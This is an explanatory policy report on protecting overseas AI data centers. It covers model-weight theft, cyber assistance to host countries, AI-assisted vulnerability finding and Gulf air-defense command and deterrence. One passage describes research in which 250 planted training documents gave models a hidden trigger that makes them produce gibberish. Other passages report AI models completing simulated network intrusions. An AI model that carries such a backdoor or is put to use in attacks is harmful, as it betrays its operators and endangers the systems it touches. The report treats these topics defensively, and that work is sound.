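The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights (its parameters). Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run the model without paying to train it. Nevo, Karpur and colleagues set out five security levels for weights in a 2024 report for RAND, an American research organization.

| Security level | Attackers the system should be able to stop |
|---|---|
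| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| SL5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

RAND's report describes 38 ways to reach the weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. A campus abroad that runs the strongest American models would be an obvious priority for a state such as China, so it should probably aim for SL5. According to RAND's report, companies would need help from national security agencies to reach that level.

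Most of the defenses limit access to the model's weights. The owner keeps few copies, lets few people and programs access them, and encrypts them wherever possible. But current methods probably can't secure future models that have to interact with the internet, according to SecurityWeek's account of the report.

Another defense is to limit how fast data can leave. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 2 terabytes at two bytes each. A thief could send them out over a 100-gigabit-per-second line in under three minutes, but a 10-megabit line would take 18 days, which gives the security team time to notice. But an owner that sends hourly backups of a training run abroad needs a fast line, so it should encrypt those backups before they leave and keep the keys somewhere else.

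Research methods are harder to protect than model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them. A patron can reduce this risk by keeping its researchers at home and using the ally's site mainly to run finished models.

An attacker may instead want to corrupt a training run so that the model performs badly or has a hidden flaw. There seems to be no public case of a state doing this to a leading model, but experiments suggest that a small amount of planted data could be enough. In 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that 250 planted documents could make models of very different sizes produce gibberish whenever a prompt contained a trigger phrase.

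The main defenses are records and checks. The operator can verify that nobody has changed the data or code, require two people to approve any change, and repeat some of the calculations on separate machines. If it repeats a randomly chosen 1 percent of training steps and an attacker has altered 500 steps, it has a 99 percent chance of repeating at least one altered step (1 − 0.99^500). If the attacker altered only 10, the chance is about 10 percent. This check can't detect planted documents, because the chips process them correctly, so the operator also has to screen its data and test the finished model. It should also keep old copies of the run. At $16 million a day for a $30 billion campus, going back ten days to a clean copy would waste $160 million.

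An attacker's third possible aim is to shut the site down. Industrial controllers run the pumps, chillers and electrical switches, so an attacker who gains access to them can stop the cooling or cut the power. Operators can keep the controllers on a separate network, restrict suppliers' remote access, and install mechanical safety devices that software can't override. They also need staff who can run the equipment by hand. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, utilities restored it within hours by sending crews to the substations.

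Chips switch themselves off when they overheat, so an attack on cooling will usually interrupt work rather than destroy hardware. Damage to a large transformer would be far more serious. The closest recent case to an attack on a data center's cooling may be a series of suspected Iranian cyberattacks on freezers at military bases, which a Nextgov headline reported in October 2026. Chillers are similar to freezers, but a data center's operator should be watching its controls much more closely than a base watches its freezers.

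### Warnings and visiting teams

The simplest form of help is a warning. If a patron's intelligence agency learns which internet addresses and malicious files an attacker is using, it can send the list to the host, whose software searches for matches and blocks them. Companies do this too, sometimes faster than governments. When Microsoft detected new data-destroying software in Ukraine just before Russia's invasion in February 2022, it updated its antivirus product within three hours, which protected customers everywhere.

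Warnings help only against tools that somebody has already seen. To find new ones, US Cyber Command sends "hunt forward" teams to other countries. The host country has to invite the team and agree on which networks it may examine. The team then works beside local staff, collecting activity records and looking for programs or logins that don't belong. The host decides what to remove. The team's findings go to the host, the Pentagon, the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and private industry, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Cyber Command Finishes its First ‘Hunt Forward’ Operation in Latin America*.

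Cyber Command ran about five hunt forward missions in 2018 and planned about 25 for 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CYBERCOM working 25 hunt forward missions this year* (2024). The 22 missions in 2023 led to the public release of more than 90 malware samples, SecurityWeek reported. By April 2026, hunt forward teams had deployed more than a hundred times to over 30 countries, including more than two dozen missions in 2025, according to U.S. Cyber Command.

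These teams are scarce. If each of the ten national partnerships in OpenAI's original plan wanted one visit a year, they would take about 40 percent of the teams' current missions. Cyber Command's total of over 8,000 missions in 2025 covers every kind of defensive and offensive operation, not just these teams' missions.

In Albania, a US Cyber Command team arrived only after the country had been attacked. Iranian hackers disrupted the government's online services in July 2022. American investigators later found that the hackers had been inside the networks for about 14 months, so a team sent earlier could have had more than a year to find them. Albania cut diplomatic ties with Iran in September, and a second attack followed. The Cyber Command team then spent about three months searching Albanian networks and learned more about the attackers' tools.

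An American team arrived in Ukraine more than two months before the 2022 invasion, according to *'Hunt Forward' cyber teams have deployed to 24 countries, including Ukraine* (Nieberg, 2023). The Financial Times reported that American soldiers and contractors found and removed data-destroying software at the state railway, which carried about a million refugees in the first ten days of the war. Similar software went unnoticed at the border police and disabled computers at a crossing into Romania. The comparison is unusually direct evidence that searching for such software can prevent damage, though it isn't a controlled test.

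The team left before the invasion and continued to help remotely. Other allies joined in, and by the end of 2024 the Tallinn Mechanism, which coordinates civilian cyber aid to Ukraine, had raised about €200 million. This help didn't stop every attack. In December 2023 Russian hackers shut down Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, which had 24 million customers. Ukraine's security service said the hackers had been in the company's systems since at least May.

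NATO members are responsible for defending their own networks, although the alliance has said since 2014 that a cyberattack could trigger Article 5, its mutual defense clause. NATO's staff defend the alliance's own networks, run exercises and help coordinate assistance when a member asks for it. The UAE and Saudi Arabia aren't members, so they would have to arrange help with individual governments or companies.

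### What AI does for defenders

To find a flaw, an AI model reads a program's code, guesses where it might fail and writes a test to check. If the test confirms the flaw, the model can propose a fix, run the program's other tests to see whether the fix broke anything, and send the result to the software's maintainers. AI labs now sell this as a service, and their best models are very good at it. Anthropic's strongest cyber model, Mythos 5.2, scored 89.6 percent on a test of rediscovering known flaws, up from 78.3 percent for the previous version, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

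Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about 50 organizations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws using an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox With Claude Mythos Preview* (Grinstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in April than in the previous 15 months combined.

Those totals would mean little if most of the reports were false alarms, as many automated bug reports used to be. The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and its emergency response team used several AI models to review 27 software projects. Maintainers confirmed 95 percent of 88 possible flaws, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). The review covered source code rather than running systems, so it wouldn't have found a stolen password or a badly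 configured controller, either of which could let an attacker into a data center.

AI also sorts security alerts. If a large site produces 5,000 a day and an analyst needs ten minutes for each, checking them all would take about 100 analysts. If a model can gather the relevant records and correctly dismiss 95 percent of the alerts, five or six analysts can check the rest. The operator still has to recheck a sample of the dismissed alerts, because attackers will try to make their activity look harmless.

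### Who gets the strongest models?

AI companies began restricting their best cyber models in 2026 because attackers could use them too. Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model to the launch partners in Project Glasswing, a program for securing widely used software. It also gave the model to more than 40 other organizations, and offered up to $100 million in usage credits across the program. In June it added about 150 organizations, including power and water companies, from more than 15 countries. It didn't name the countries.

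OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program verifies users' identities and then relaxes some of the model's restrictions. In April the company demonstrated GPT-5.4-Cyber to American agencies and governments in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Government applicants went through the same vetting as companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). In May OpenAI also offered access to the European Commission, while Anthropic was under pressure to do the same, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

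Allies soon learned that they could easily lose access. On June 12, an American export control order barred every foreign national from two of Anthropic's newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees, so the company had to disable both models for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). ENISA, which had been invited to join Glasswing, learned that it could no longer take part, according to Techzine's *Small group of users retains access to Mythos*.

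Even parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, lost access to Mythos 5 (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*, 2026). About 100 organizations regained access two weeks later (Nextgov, *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models*, 2026). When the US government lifted the order at the end of June, it cleared Mythos 5 for American organizations first. Anthropic said it would work with the government to extend access to its foreign partners (MLex, *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026).

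A similar order could weaken a Gulf data center's defenses during an attack. An American company might still be able to use the model to defend the site, but its Emirati engineers couldn't. Ukraine has waited weeks for permission to receive Patriot missiles, but a software provider can withdraw a model already in use within hours. A host should therefore keep a second set of tools that it can run itself, even if they are weaker.

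Access for allies has since widened. In August OpenAI created two tiers of access for vetted defenders under its Daybreak program. The more powerful tier lets them check whether an attacker could exploit a flaw, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). By November the users of OpenAI's models included NATO's communications agency, ENISA, Ukraine's digital ministry, and the national cyber agencies of France, Germany and Poland, Fox and Lion reported. ENISA had used the models to find four flaws in software that EU institutions run, all of which now have fixes.

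All the governments on that list are European. OpenAI is a partner in Stargate UAE, so it has its own reasons to protect the site, whether or not the Emirati government qualifies for the program. The power company and telecoms operators that the campus depends on may not get the same protection.

### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

Anthropic says the bottleneck has moved from finding software flaws to confirming, reporting and patching them. If a software maker learns of 500 flaws a month and can fix 200, it will have 3,600 unfixed flaws after a year. AI can write many of the patches, but people still have to test them and install them on working equipment. This is hardest for a data center's power and cooling controllers, which the operator can't easily restart while the chips are running.

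Releasing a patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Google reported in November that hackers were using AI to find flaws by working backward from the patches that fix them, according to the Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Anyone who hasn't installed a patch may therefore be in more danger after its release than before.

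Installing patches in a hurry can cause outages. On November 17 an NSA network for classified messages went down. The agency described the work as routine maintenance, but Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said some systems had failed to restart after urgent patches for PHP, a programming language that many websites use. AI had helped find the flaws. Microsoft blamed its worldwide outage six days earlier on a defect in a network fix and said AI had not caused it. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems* that former security officials see the same danger in rushed fixes.

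An operator can compare the risk of patching quickly with the risk of waiting. Suppose downtime costs $16 million a day and a hurried patch has a 2 percent chance of causing a day of it, for an expected cost of $320,000. If leaving the flaw open carries a 1 percent chance of a three-week shutdown, the expected cost is $3.4 million, so the operator should patch at once. It can reduce the risk further by patching one building first. If the flaw is minor, it may be better to wait a week and see whether the patch causes trouble elsewhere.

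The same models also help attackers. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute last spring, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network in 2 of 10 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 3, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). At a 30 percent success rate, an attacker would have a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. The simulation had no defenders, so a well-monitored data center should be harder to breach. But a later version of Mythos completed all of the institute's attack simulations, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. In February the institute estimated that AI's cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, and the newest models were already ahead of that trend.

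Restricting access to American models gives defenders some time. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and Nextgov reported soon afterward that Chinese open models were approaching similar cyber skills. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, told the Associated Press that AI is still better at exploiting flaws than at fixing them. Defenders have one lasting advantage because they can examine their own code and networks before an attacker sees them, but they lose much of it if they take months to act on what they find.

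### Cheaper than air defense, but it needs more trust

A software patch can protect every ally that uses the software, and installing it in one country doesn't use up another's supply, whereas a $4 million Patriot interceptor can protect only one place once. OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* says NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) a month. At Anthropic's list prices for Mythos 5.2, that would cost $2.4 million if the model only read text and $12 million if it only wrote it. A month of AI-assisted defense for NATO's core institutions might therefore cost about as much as one to three Patriot interceptors.

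That comparison makes cyber defense look slightly better than it is, because it leaves out the people who check the results and install the fixes. Warnings also lose their value once attackers change their tools. Still, protecting a tenth ally costs far less than protecting the first, which isn't true of missile batteries.

The harder problem is trusting the host with a precise warning, which can reveal how the patron obtained it. If an American agency has secretly gained access to an attacker's server and tells a host exactly which files are coming, a leak from the host could lead the attacker to shut the agency out. The agency may therefore remove details or delay the warning, which makes it less useful. It can avoid some of this loss by sending only the technical signs of an attack, without saying who is behind the attack or how the agency learned of it.

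Hosts have reasons to be wary too. A hunt forward team may see sensitive government files or a company's trade secrets, and its findings go to several American agencies. General Joshua Rudd, who leads Cyber Command, also leads the NSA. A host may wonder whether the team will also spy on it, given precedents such as the 2013 reports that the NSA had monitored German Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone. The patron's networks may not be safe either. The Associated Press reported in November that hackers had breached an unclassified CIA system.

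The UAE's cybersecurity strategy for 2025–2031 introduces a strict system of approvals and supply-chain checks, according to Chambers and Partners' *Cybersecurity 2026*. A foreign team may have to go through that process before connecting its equipment to a campus network, and this could take too long after an attack has begun.

The United States in turn has to decide how far to trust the host. Local staff at a campus might be able to steal weights, and American officials worried for years about the Emirati firm G42's ties to Chinese technology companies. G42 agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. An American operator can also keep control of the encryption keys for the weights. This makes theft harder, but it lets the operator switch off the models, which a host may dislike as much as a foreign team on its network.

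Cooperation requires only limited trust, because the host can set different access for each network. The networks that control power and cooling hold little secret data, so a host can let American specialists search them without giving them access to government files. On more sensitive networks, the host's own staff can run American tools and send back only the suspicious files. The American cloud companies at the site can search their own servers. Albania gave American teams access to government networks while recovering from a cyberattack, and Ukraine did so when it expected an invasion. A Gulf host can agree on terms before it faces such an emergency, and those terms should cover what happens if Washington restricts the tools again.

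## Who decides to fire when a system protects another country?

In the Gulf, each country appears to decide for itself when its air defense crews fire. The United States supplies much of the warning, places advisers with the crews and hosts the cell where the countries coordinate. But US Central Command has published nothing showing that an American officer has the power to order an Emirati or Saudi battery to shoot. American commanders control the American batteries in the region, so a missile heading for a data center in the UAE could come within range of two batteries with separate chains of command.

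### What the American-led system can do

The system's hub is the Combined Air Operations Center at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar, where representatives of 17 nations coordinate military aircraft across the Middle East. On January 12, 2026, less than seven weeks before the war, Central Command opened an air and missile defense cell inside it, called the Middle Eastern Air Defense – Combined Defense Operations Cell (MEAD-CDOC). American and partner officers there plan exercises, run drills, share threat warnings and respond to contingencies, according to CENTCOM's *U.S., Regional Partners Open New Air Defense Operations Cell in Qatar* (2026).

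The US Army also opened joint command posts with Qatar and Bahrain in 2025. Cooper told the Senate that every partner that owns Patriots had one by May 2026. He also described Combined Air Defense Augmentation Teams, groups of American soldiers who work inside partners' Patriot units. The teams make sure warnings arrive in time, help keep the units ready and handle the "deconfliction of shot doctrine", which means agreeing on who fires at what so that two crews don't waste interceptors on one missile.

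| Part of the system | Who works there | Role toward the host's crews |
|---|---|---|
| Combined Air Operations Center | Officers from 17 nations | Coordinates aircraft |
| MEAD-CDOC | Mostly partner officers, with Americans | Warns and coordinates |
| Bilateral command post | US Army and one host | Plans and coordinates |
| Augmentation team | US soldiers in a host's Patriot unit | Warns and advises |
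| Host's own air operations center | The host's officers | Commands |

In his account of air defense, Cooper doesn't say who gives the order to fire. Alotaibi treats that authority as national and expects it to stay so. Kristian Alexander, an analyst at a UAE-based defense institute, describes a broader role for the new cell than Central Command does. He says in Breaking Defense's *US launches air defense operations cell in Qatar with Gulf states* that it would synchronize "engagement decisions" among partners in near real time. His account is compatible with Alotaibi's if the cell recommends which country should shoot and that country then gives the order.

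### One missile, from warning to launch

If Iran fired a ballistic missile at a data center near Abu Dhabi, American satellites would detect the launch. The UAE could not use the warning until the United States released it.

The warning passes through Al Udeid to the UAE's air operations center, and the American team inside an Emirati Patriot unit may receive it too. The UAE then decides how to use its own weapons. A radar in Qatar or Bahrain may track the missile before any Emirati radar does, but the country that owns the radar must agree to share its data.

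Once Emirati officers have identified the missile and chosen a battery, the order to launch comes from an Emirati commander.

An American battery at Al Dhafra Air Base might also be able to fire. Its crew doesn't need Emirati orders to defend itself, because American rules of engagement give every unit that right. But under the public part of those rules, only the president or the secretary of defense can authorize the crew to defend foreign property. One of them presumably did so for the Gulf in 2026, since American crews helped protect Arab partners, but the wartime rules are secret.

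Suppose a missile takes five minutes to arrive and has to be intercepted a minute before impact, and the interceptor needs a minute to reach it. The crew has to launch by the end of the third minute. If the warning takes one minute and tracking and identification take another, one minute remains for all the decisions. No minister can hold a consultation in that time, so the host has to give its commanders advance permission to fire.

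The public record leaves out the most important details. It doesn't show how far down the chain of command the UAE has delegated that permission, or whether American launch warnings reach the UAE automatically. It also doesn't show who shoots first when an American and an Emirati battery can both reach the missile, or whether an American adviser can stop an Emirati crew from firing.

Advance permission to fire is easiest to give for ballistic missiles, because no friendly aircraft flies like one. Drones and cruise missiles are harder to tell apart from aircraft. In January 2020 an Iranian crew mistook a Ukrainian airliner leaving Tehran for a cruise missile and shot it down, killing all 176 people on board. Commanders manage this risk by changing when crews may fire. A loose rule lets a crew shoot at anything it hasn't identified as friendly, while a strict rule lets it shoot only at what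 it has identified as hostile. A data center near a busy airport or air base needs the strict rule more often, so more drones will get through.

### How the arrangement worked in the war

Cooper called the system the main reason Iran's attacks did far less damage than intended and said that none of his other initiatives had brought a higher return. But he was judging his own project, and American and Israeli strikes on launchers also reduced the damage. The interception totals he cited don't show how much the system helped, because a country can shoot down missiles aimed at itself without much help from its neighbors. A better test would be how often one country's radar or battery protected another country, but Cooper gave no figures for that. The Middle East Institute's *US Central Command*, updated in late July, concludes that the partners can coordinate effectively when they need to but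 haven't achieved full regional integration.

The worst known failure came on the third day of the war, when Kuwaiti forces mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait at about 7 a.m. local time on March 2. CENTCOM confirmed the losses and said all six crew members had ejected safely (*Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe*, 2026). Valduga (2026) reports in *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* that Congressional Research Service data also list the three jets as lost to friendly fire.

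Central Command attributed the shootdown to "Kuwaiti air defenses", but the shooter was more likely a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fighter than a missile battery, according to three people cited in EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles*. Binnie's *Iranian F-5 pilots claim credit for Kuwaiti friendly fire shootdowns* reports that Iranian pilots later said on state television that they had flown two old F-5 jets into Kuwait to attack an American camp, and that their intrusion caused the confusion in which a Kuwaiti jet fired. Iran had an obvious reason to take credit, so this is weak evidence for the cause, though Central Command did say that Iranian aircraft were among the attackers at the time.

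A single chain of command wouldn't have ruled out such a mistake. On December 4 an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz after "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to Central Command's preliminary assessment, reported in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after 'incorrect targeting'* (Slayton, 2026). Two years earlier the US Navy shot down one of its own fighters over the Red Sea. Sharing the positions of friendly aircraft with every crew probably does more to prevent these accidents than changing who commands the crews.

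Duplicated shots are harder to trace. Cooper's teams exist partly to prevent them, but he didn't say how many occurred. If each interceptor has a 70 percent chance of success, a battery that fires two at each of 100 missiles stops 91. If a second country's battery also fires two at each, the defenders stop 99, but stopping those eight additional missiles takes 200 more interceptors, or about 25 interceptors ($100 million) per missile. The opposite mistake could be worse, because if each crew assumes that the other will fire, neither shoots at the missile.

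Iran also attacked the hub itself, hitting Al Udeid, where its targets included one of the most expensive American early-warning radars. In August the Combined Strategic Analysis Group's *Designing USCENTCOM’s Post-U.S.-Iran War Environment* (2026), a paper by international officers at Central Command, warned that the headquarters in Qatar and Bahrain concentrate risk in fixed places within reach of Iranian missiles and drones. It suggests spreading out command functions, with mobile backups and more support from the United States.

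Because the UAE controls its own batteries, its commanders could still order their crews to fire if a missile destroyed the cell at Al Udeid, though they would lose warnings and coordination.

### Why the Gulf states have no joint air defense command

The six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) have promised for decades to defend one another. They agreed to create a joint force, Peninsula Shield, in 1984, according to Chatham House's *Israel’s attack on Qatar shows why it’s time for a Gulf defence* (2025). They signed a defense agreement in 2000 and set up a Unified Military Command in 2013. They were still working to finalize a joint air shield in December 2025, and all six took part in an air defense exercise in Saudi Arabia the following month, according to The National's *Gulf forces launch joint military exercise in Saudi Arabia* (2026), but Iran attacked before the shield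 was ready.

Rivalry among the members is the main obstacle. In 2017 Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Bahrain cut ties with Qatar and closed their borders to it for more than three years. The members also disagree about Iran, Yemen and Israel. Alotaibi, a Saudi policy specialist, writes that the smaller states fear that larger neighbors will control them, and the larger ones fear that collective decisions will slow them down.

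Those disputes make radar data sensitive. A live feed shows a neighbor what a radar can detect and, over time, where its blind spots are. A government that remembers the 2017 blockade has good reason to worry about who might use that knowledge later.

The equipment is also hard to connect. According to Schiavi's *A Turning Point for Gulf Security*, Gulf forces' systems come from many suppliers and use different protocols, and the countries have held few exercises to make them work together. Software can translate between many of these protocols. But the United States also controls how its customers share American data and technology with other countries, so even two Patriot owners may need Washington's permission to connect their systems.

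It is much easier for each state to connect to the United States than to every other state. Six countries need six links to a common hub, but 15 to connect every pair directly. Alotaibi argues that this has removed much of the pressure to build direct links and leaves the region dependent on the United States, whose attention may be elsewhere. His example is an attack in which one state's radar detects the missile, a second state has the best-placed interceptor and a third is the target. A missile aimed at Bahrain, for instance, might appear first on a Qatari radar and pass within range of a Saudi battery. Unless the three governments have agreed on the rules beforehand, they will lose time while the missile is in flight.

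In a step prompted by the war, GCC defense ministers on November 10 approved a forward headquarters in Kuwait with its own forces, under the Unified Military Command. They didn't disclose its size, composition or exact duties, according to Gulf Times' *GCC converges for forward military command in Kuwait* (2026). Malvisi's *Will the GCC’s new military command in Kuwait strengthen Gulf defenses* (2026) reported analysts' view that its success would depend partly on shared intelligence and on authority to respond without long political consultations. Members have found those two things the hardest to give up, so it would be unwise to plan a data center's defense around the new headquarters yet.

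### When one partner attacks another

On September 9, 2025, Israel attacked Hamas figures in Doha, the capital of Qatar. About 15 Israeli jets fired ten weapons from over the Red Sea, according to reports that Schiavi cites. The weapons were ballistic missiles that flew very high across Saudi Arabia. Neither the Qatari nor the American defenses responded, even though Qatar hosts the largest US base in the region.

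American officials said the Pentagon had no advance warning, so the crews at Al Udeid couldn't activate their systems in time. Other reports say the missiles flew beyond the effective reach of the defenses, and both accounts may be true. The previous June, Qatari Patriots had reportedly stopped nearly all the missiles that Iran fired at Al Udeid, but their crews had American early warning, and Iran had signaled the attack beforehand. There is no public evidence that anyone ordered crews to let the Israeli missiles through.

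Still, a host can't be sure in advance that American officers would warn it about an attack by another US partner. In this strike, they would have had to warn Qatar about Israel, and both countries work with Central Command. Ryan Bohl of the risk consultancy RANE told Breaking Defense that the United States created MEAD-CDOC partly to reinforce the defense pledge it gave Qatar after the strike. The pledge covers "any armed attack", but neither it nor the announcement of the cell explains what American crews would do if the attacker were another US partner.

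A host could reduce this risk by asking Washington to pass on every launch warning automatically, whichever country fired. American officers would then not have to choose between two partners during an attack. The host would also need its own radars covering every direction, since the Israeli missiles approached Qatar from the northwest, across friendly territory.

### How NATO does it

NATO has gone much further in sharing command. The Supreme Allied Commander Europe, who has always been an American officer, is responsible for the alliance's integrated air and missile defense in peace and war. Regional operations centers can order one member's fighters to take off and patrol another's airspace. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have no fighters, so allies have patrolled their airspace since 2004.

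During the Cold War, NATO also put missile batteries from several countries in a belt across West Germany. Each unit, whatever its nationality, defended its part of the belt and followed NATO's orders. More recently, Russian drones entered Poland within a day of the Doha strike, and Dutch F-35s helped shoot some of them down. The Dutch pilots could act quickly because the two governments had settled the arrangements in advance.

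NATO governments can still restrict what their forces may do, and each decides for itself whether to shoot down a hijacked airliner over its territory. Most ground-based batteries stay under national command until a government hands them over to NATO. NATO plans for attacks from outside the alliance, so its system would be of little use to Greece or Turkey if one attacked the other.

Alotaibi thinks the Gulf states should settle procedures in advance, as NATO does, without copying its command structure. He would start with a shared warning network, in which each state chooses which data to release automatically. The states would then agree on a few responses that officers could carry out without asking for permission, though each government would keep a veto. Sharing intelligence would come last because it requires the most trust. This is a realistic plan for countries that were blockading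 one another as recently as 2021. The first step alone would give a crew in Abu Dhabi more time.

### Who would put a data center first?

The most important choice usually comes before an attack, when commanders decide where to put the batteries. American planners rank sites by how critical and vulnerable they are and how likely an enemy is to attack them, then list the ones they have enough weapons to defend. A senior American commander approves the list for American batteries. The host government makes its own list for the batteries it owns.

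A recent decision suggests that the United States gives energy sites high priority. *U.S. sent more Patriots to protect Saudi, Qatari energy sites* (Ravid, 2026) reported on October 2 that Washington had sent extra Patriot missiles to Saudi Arabia and Qatar as it prepared for major new combat operations. Washington wanted to reassure both countries that their key energy facilities would be protected, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US reportedly sends Patriot missile batteries to Saudi Arabia, Qatar*. Energy exports fund much of Gulf governments' spending, and losing them raises fuel prices for American voters. An outage at an AI campus doesn't yet have a comparable effect on Gulf governments or American voters.

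The two countries' lists of what to protect may conflict. Suppose one missile is heading for a port in Abu Dhabi and another for the AI campus there, and there are only enough interceptors left to engage one. The UAE might save the port, which brings in food, while an American official might prefer the campus, which holds American chips. The country whose battery has the interceptors decides. A patron that sends its own battery to guard a campus therefore gains a say in what the host protects, and the host may want a written agreement on priorities before it accepts the battery.

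The companies have no formal role in either chain of command. OpenAI and Oracle can lobby Washington and ask the UAE to put the campus on its list. G42 is better placed, because its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the UAE's national security adviser.

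## Do batteries crewed by the patron's soldiers deter attacks?

A patron that sends its own battery to defend an ally's data center also sends a crew, about 90 people for a THAAD battery. Trained soldiers from the host country could shoot down missiles equally well, but the patron's crew adds another kind of protection, because an attack might kill some of them and the patron might then retaliate. Strategists call a small force placed in danger for this reason a tripwire.

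Research and history both suggest that attackers usually pay more attention to what a battery can stop than to whose soldiers operate it.

### Schelling's argument

The economist Thomas Schelling made the best-known case for tripwires in *Arms and Influence* (1966). His example was West Berlin, a city surrounded by communist East Germany, where the United States and its allies had about 12,000 troops. They could not have stopped the Soviet army, but Schelling wrote that they could die "in a manner that guarantees that the action cannot stop there". *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), by the political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast, quotes this line and disputes his argument.

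The argument has four steps:

1. An attacker doubts that the patron would go to war just to keep a promise.
2. The patron stations soldiers where the attacker can't reach its target without killing some of them.
3. Their deaths would make it very hard for the patron's leaders to stay out, because voters would want revenge and other allies would stop trusting the patron.
4. The attacker foresees this and leaves the ally alone.

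The second step works poorly for a data center because an attacker can hit the site while avoiding the Americans stationed nearby. The Soviet army couldn't have taken West Berlin without fighting the garrison, but a drone can burn a transformer without hitting an air-defense battery two kilometers away.

In the earlier example, the attacker would gain 10 from disabling a data center and lose 15 from a response, so by George's formula it would hold back only if it saw at least a 67 percent chance of a response. Suppose it puts that chance at 10 percent if only equipment burns and 50 percent if American soldiers die. If the attack has a one-in-four chance of killing any of the crew, the overall chance of a response is 20 percent, far below the 67 percent needed to deter it.

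Now suppose the battery stops nine weapons in ten. The attacker's expected gain falls from 10 to 1, and a 7 percent chance of a response is enough to deter it. The interceptors therefore contribute far more to deterrence than the danger to the crew does, at least until the attacker sends enough weapons to overwhelm the battery.

### What researchers have found

One of Reiter and Poast's two objections to Schelling is that soldiers' deaths don't reliably lead to war. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation and naval recruitment fell by 15 percent. After attacks killed American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the United States eventually withdrew.

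Their other objection is that an attacker may strike anyway if it expects to win before help arrives. In March 1949 the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, asked North Korea's leader, Kim Il Sung, how many American troops were in South Korea. Kim said up to 20,000, and Stalin refused to support an invasion. By September the North Koreans estimated that only 500 to 2,400 were left. Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting that it be quick so the Americans wouldn't have time to respond.

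The Korean case fits the theory well, but a lot else changed between those two decisions. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and the communists won China's civil war that autumn. Either event could have made Stalin bolder. Reiter and Poast also argue that a large British force in Belgium could have deterred Germany in 1914. They argue that a token force would have failed because German generals already expected Britain to join the fight, but too late. This is plausible but untestable, since Britain had no troops in Belgium.

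The Soviet archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, so the garrison there may have had nothing to deter.

Researchers use survey experiments to test whether soldiers' deaths change public opinion. They give randomly chosen groups different versions of a story and compare their answers. Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward ran two such experiments on Americans for *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021). Hypothetical attacks on troops overseas raised support for escalation only modestly, and the answers fit a desire for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation. According to Ward, officials at a workshop on NATO's forces in the Baltics were also skeptical of tripwires.

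Surveys record first reactions to a story, and in a real crisis a president could inflame or calm them. An explicit promise may also make deaths matter more to the public. In an experiment by Michael Tomz that Reiter and Poast describe, participants read about a president who threatened to push out an invader and then did nothing. They disapproved more strongly if they had also read that 20 Americans died in the initial fighting. A crew in Qatar, which has a public American pledge of defense, might therefore be a somewhat better tripwire than one in the UAE, which has no such pledge.

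Some researchers are more favorable to forces on an ally's soil. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism makes even a small force commit its government to respond if the force is attacked. *Being There* (Gartzke and Kagotani, 2017) uses data since World War II to compare American forces on an ally's territory with those stationed nearby. Deterrence failed less often when a larger share was on the ally's territory, and more often when a larger share was nearby. But forces on an ally's territory can also fight sooner, so this result doesn't show whether their exposure or their firepower made the difference.

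Allies seem to want firepower as well as troops. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg (2018), in *Rethinking Reassurance*, report that former senior officials from the Baltic states valued American troops on their soil but also wanted advanced weapons, particularly against Russian aircraft. One former Estonian official said such weapons make tripwire forces more effective. Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg recommend drones and ship-based air defenses, because a president has less reason to withdraw forces that are in less danger. Their evidence comes from allies, however, and weapons that reassure allies may not deter an attacker.

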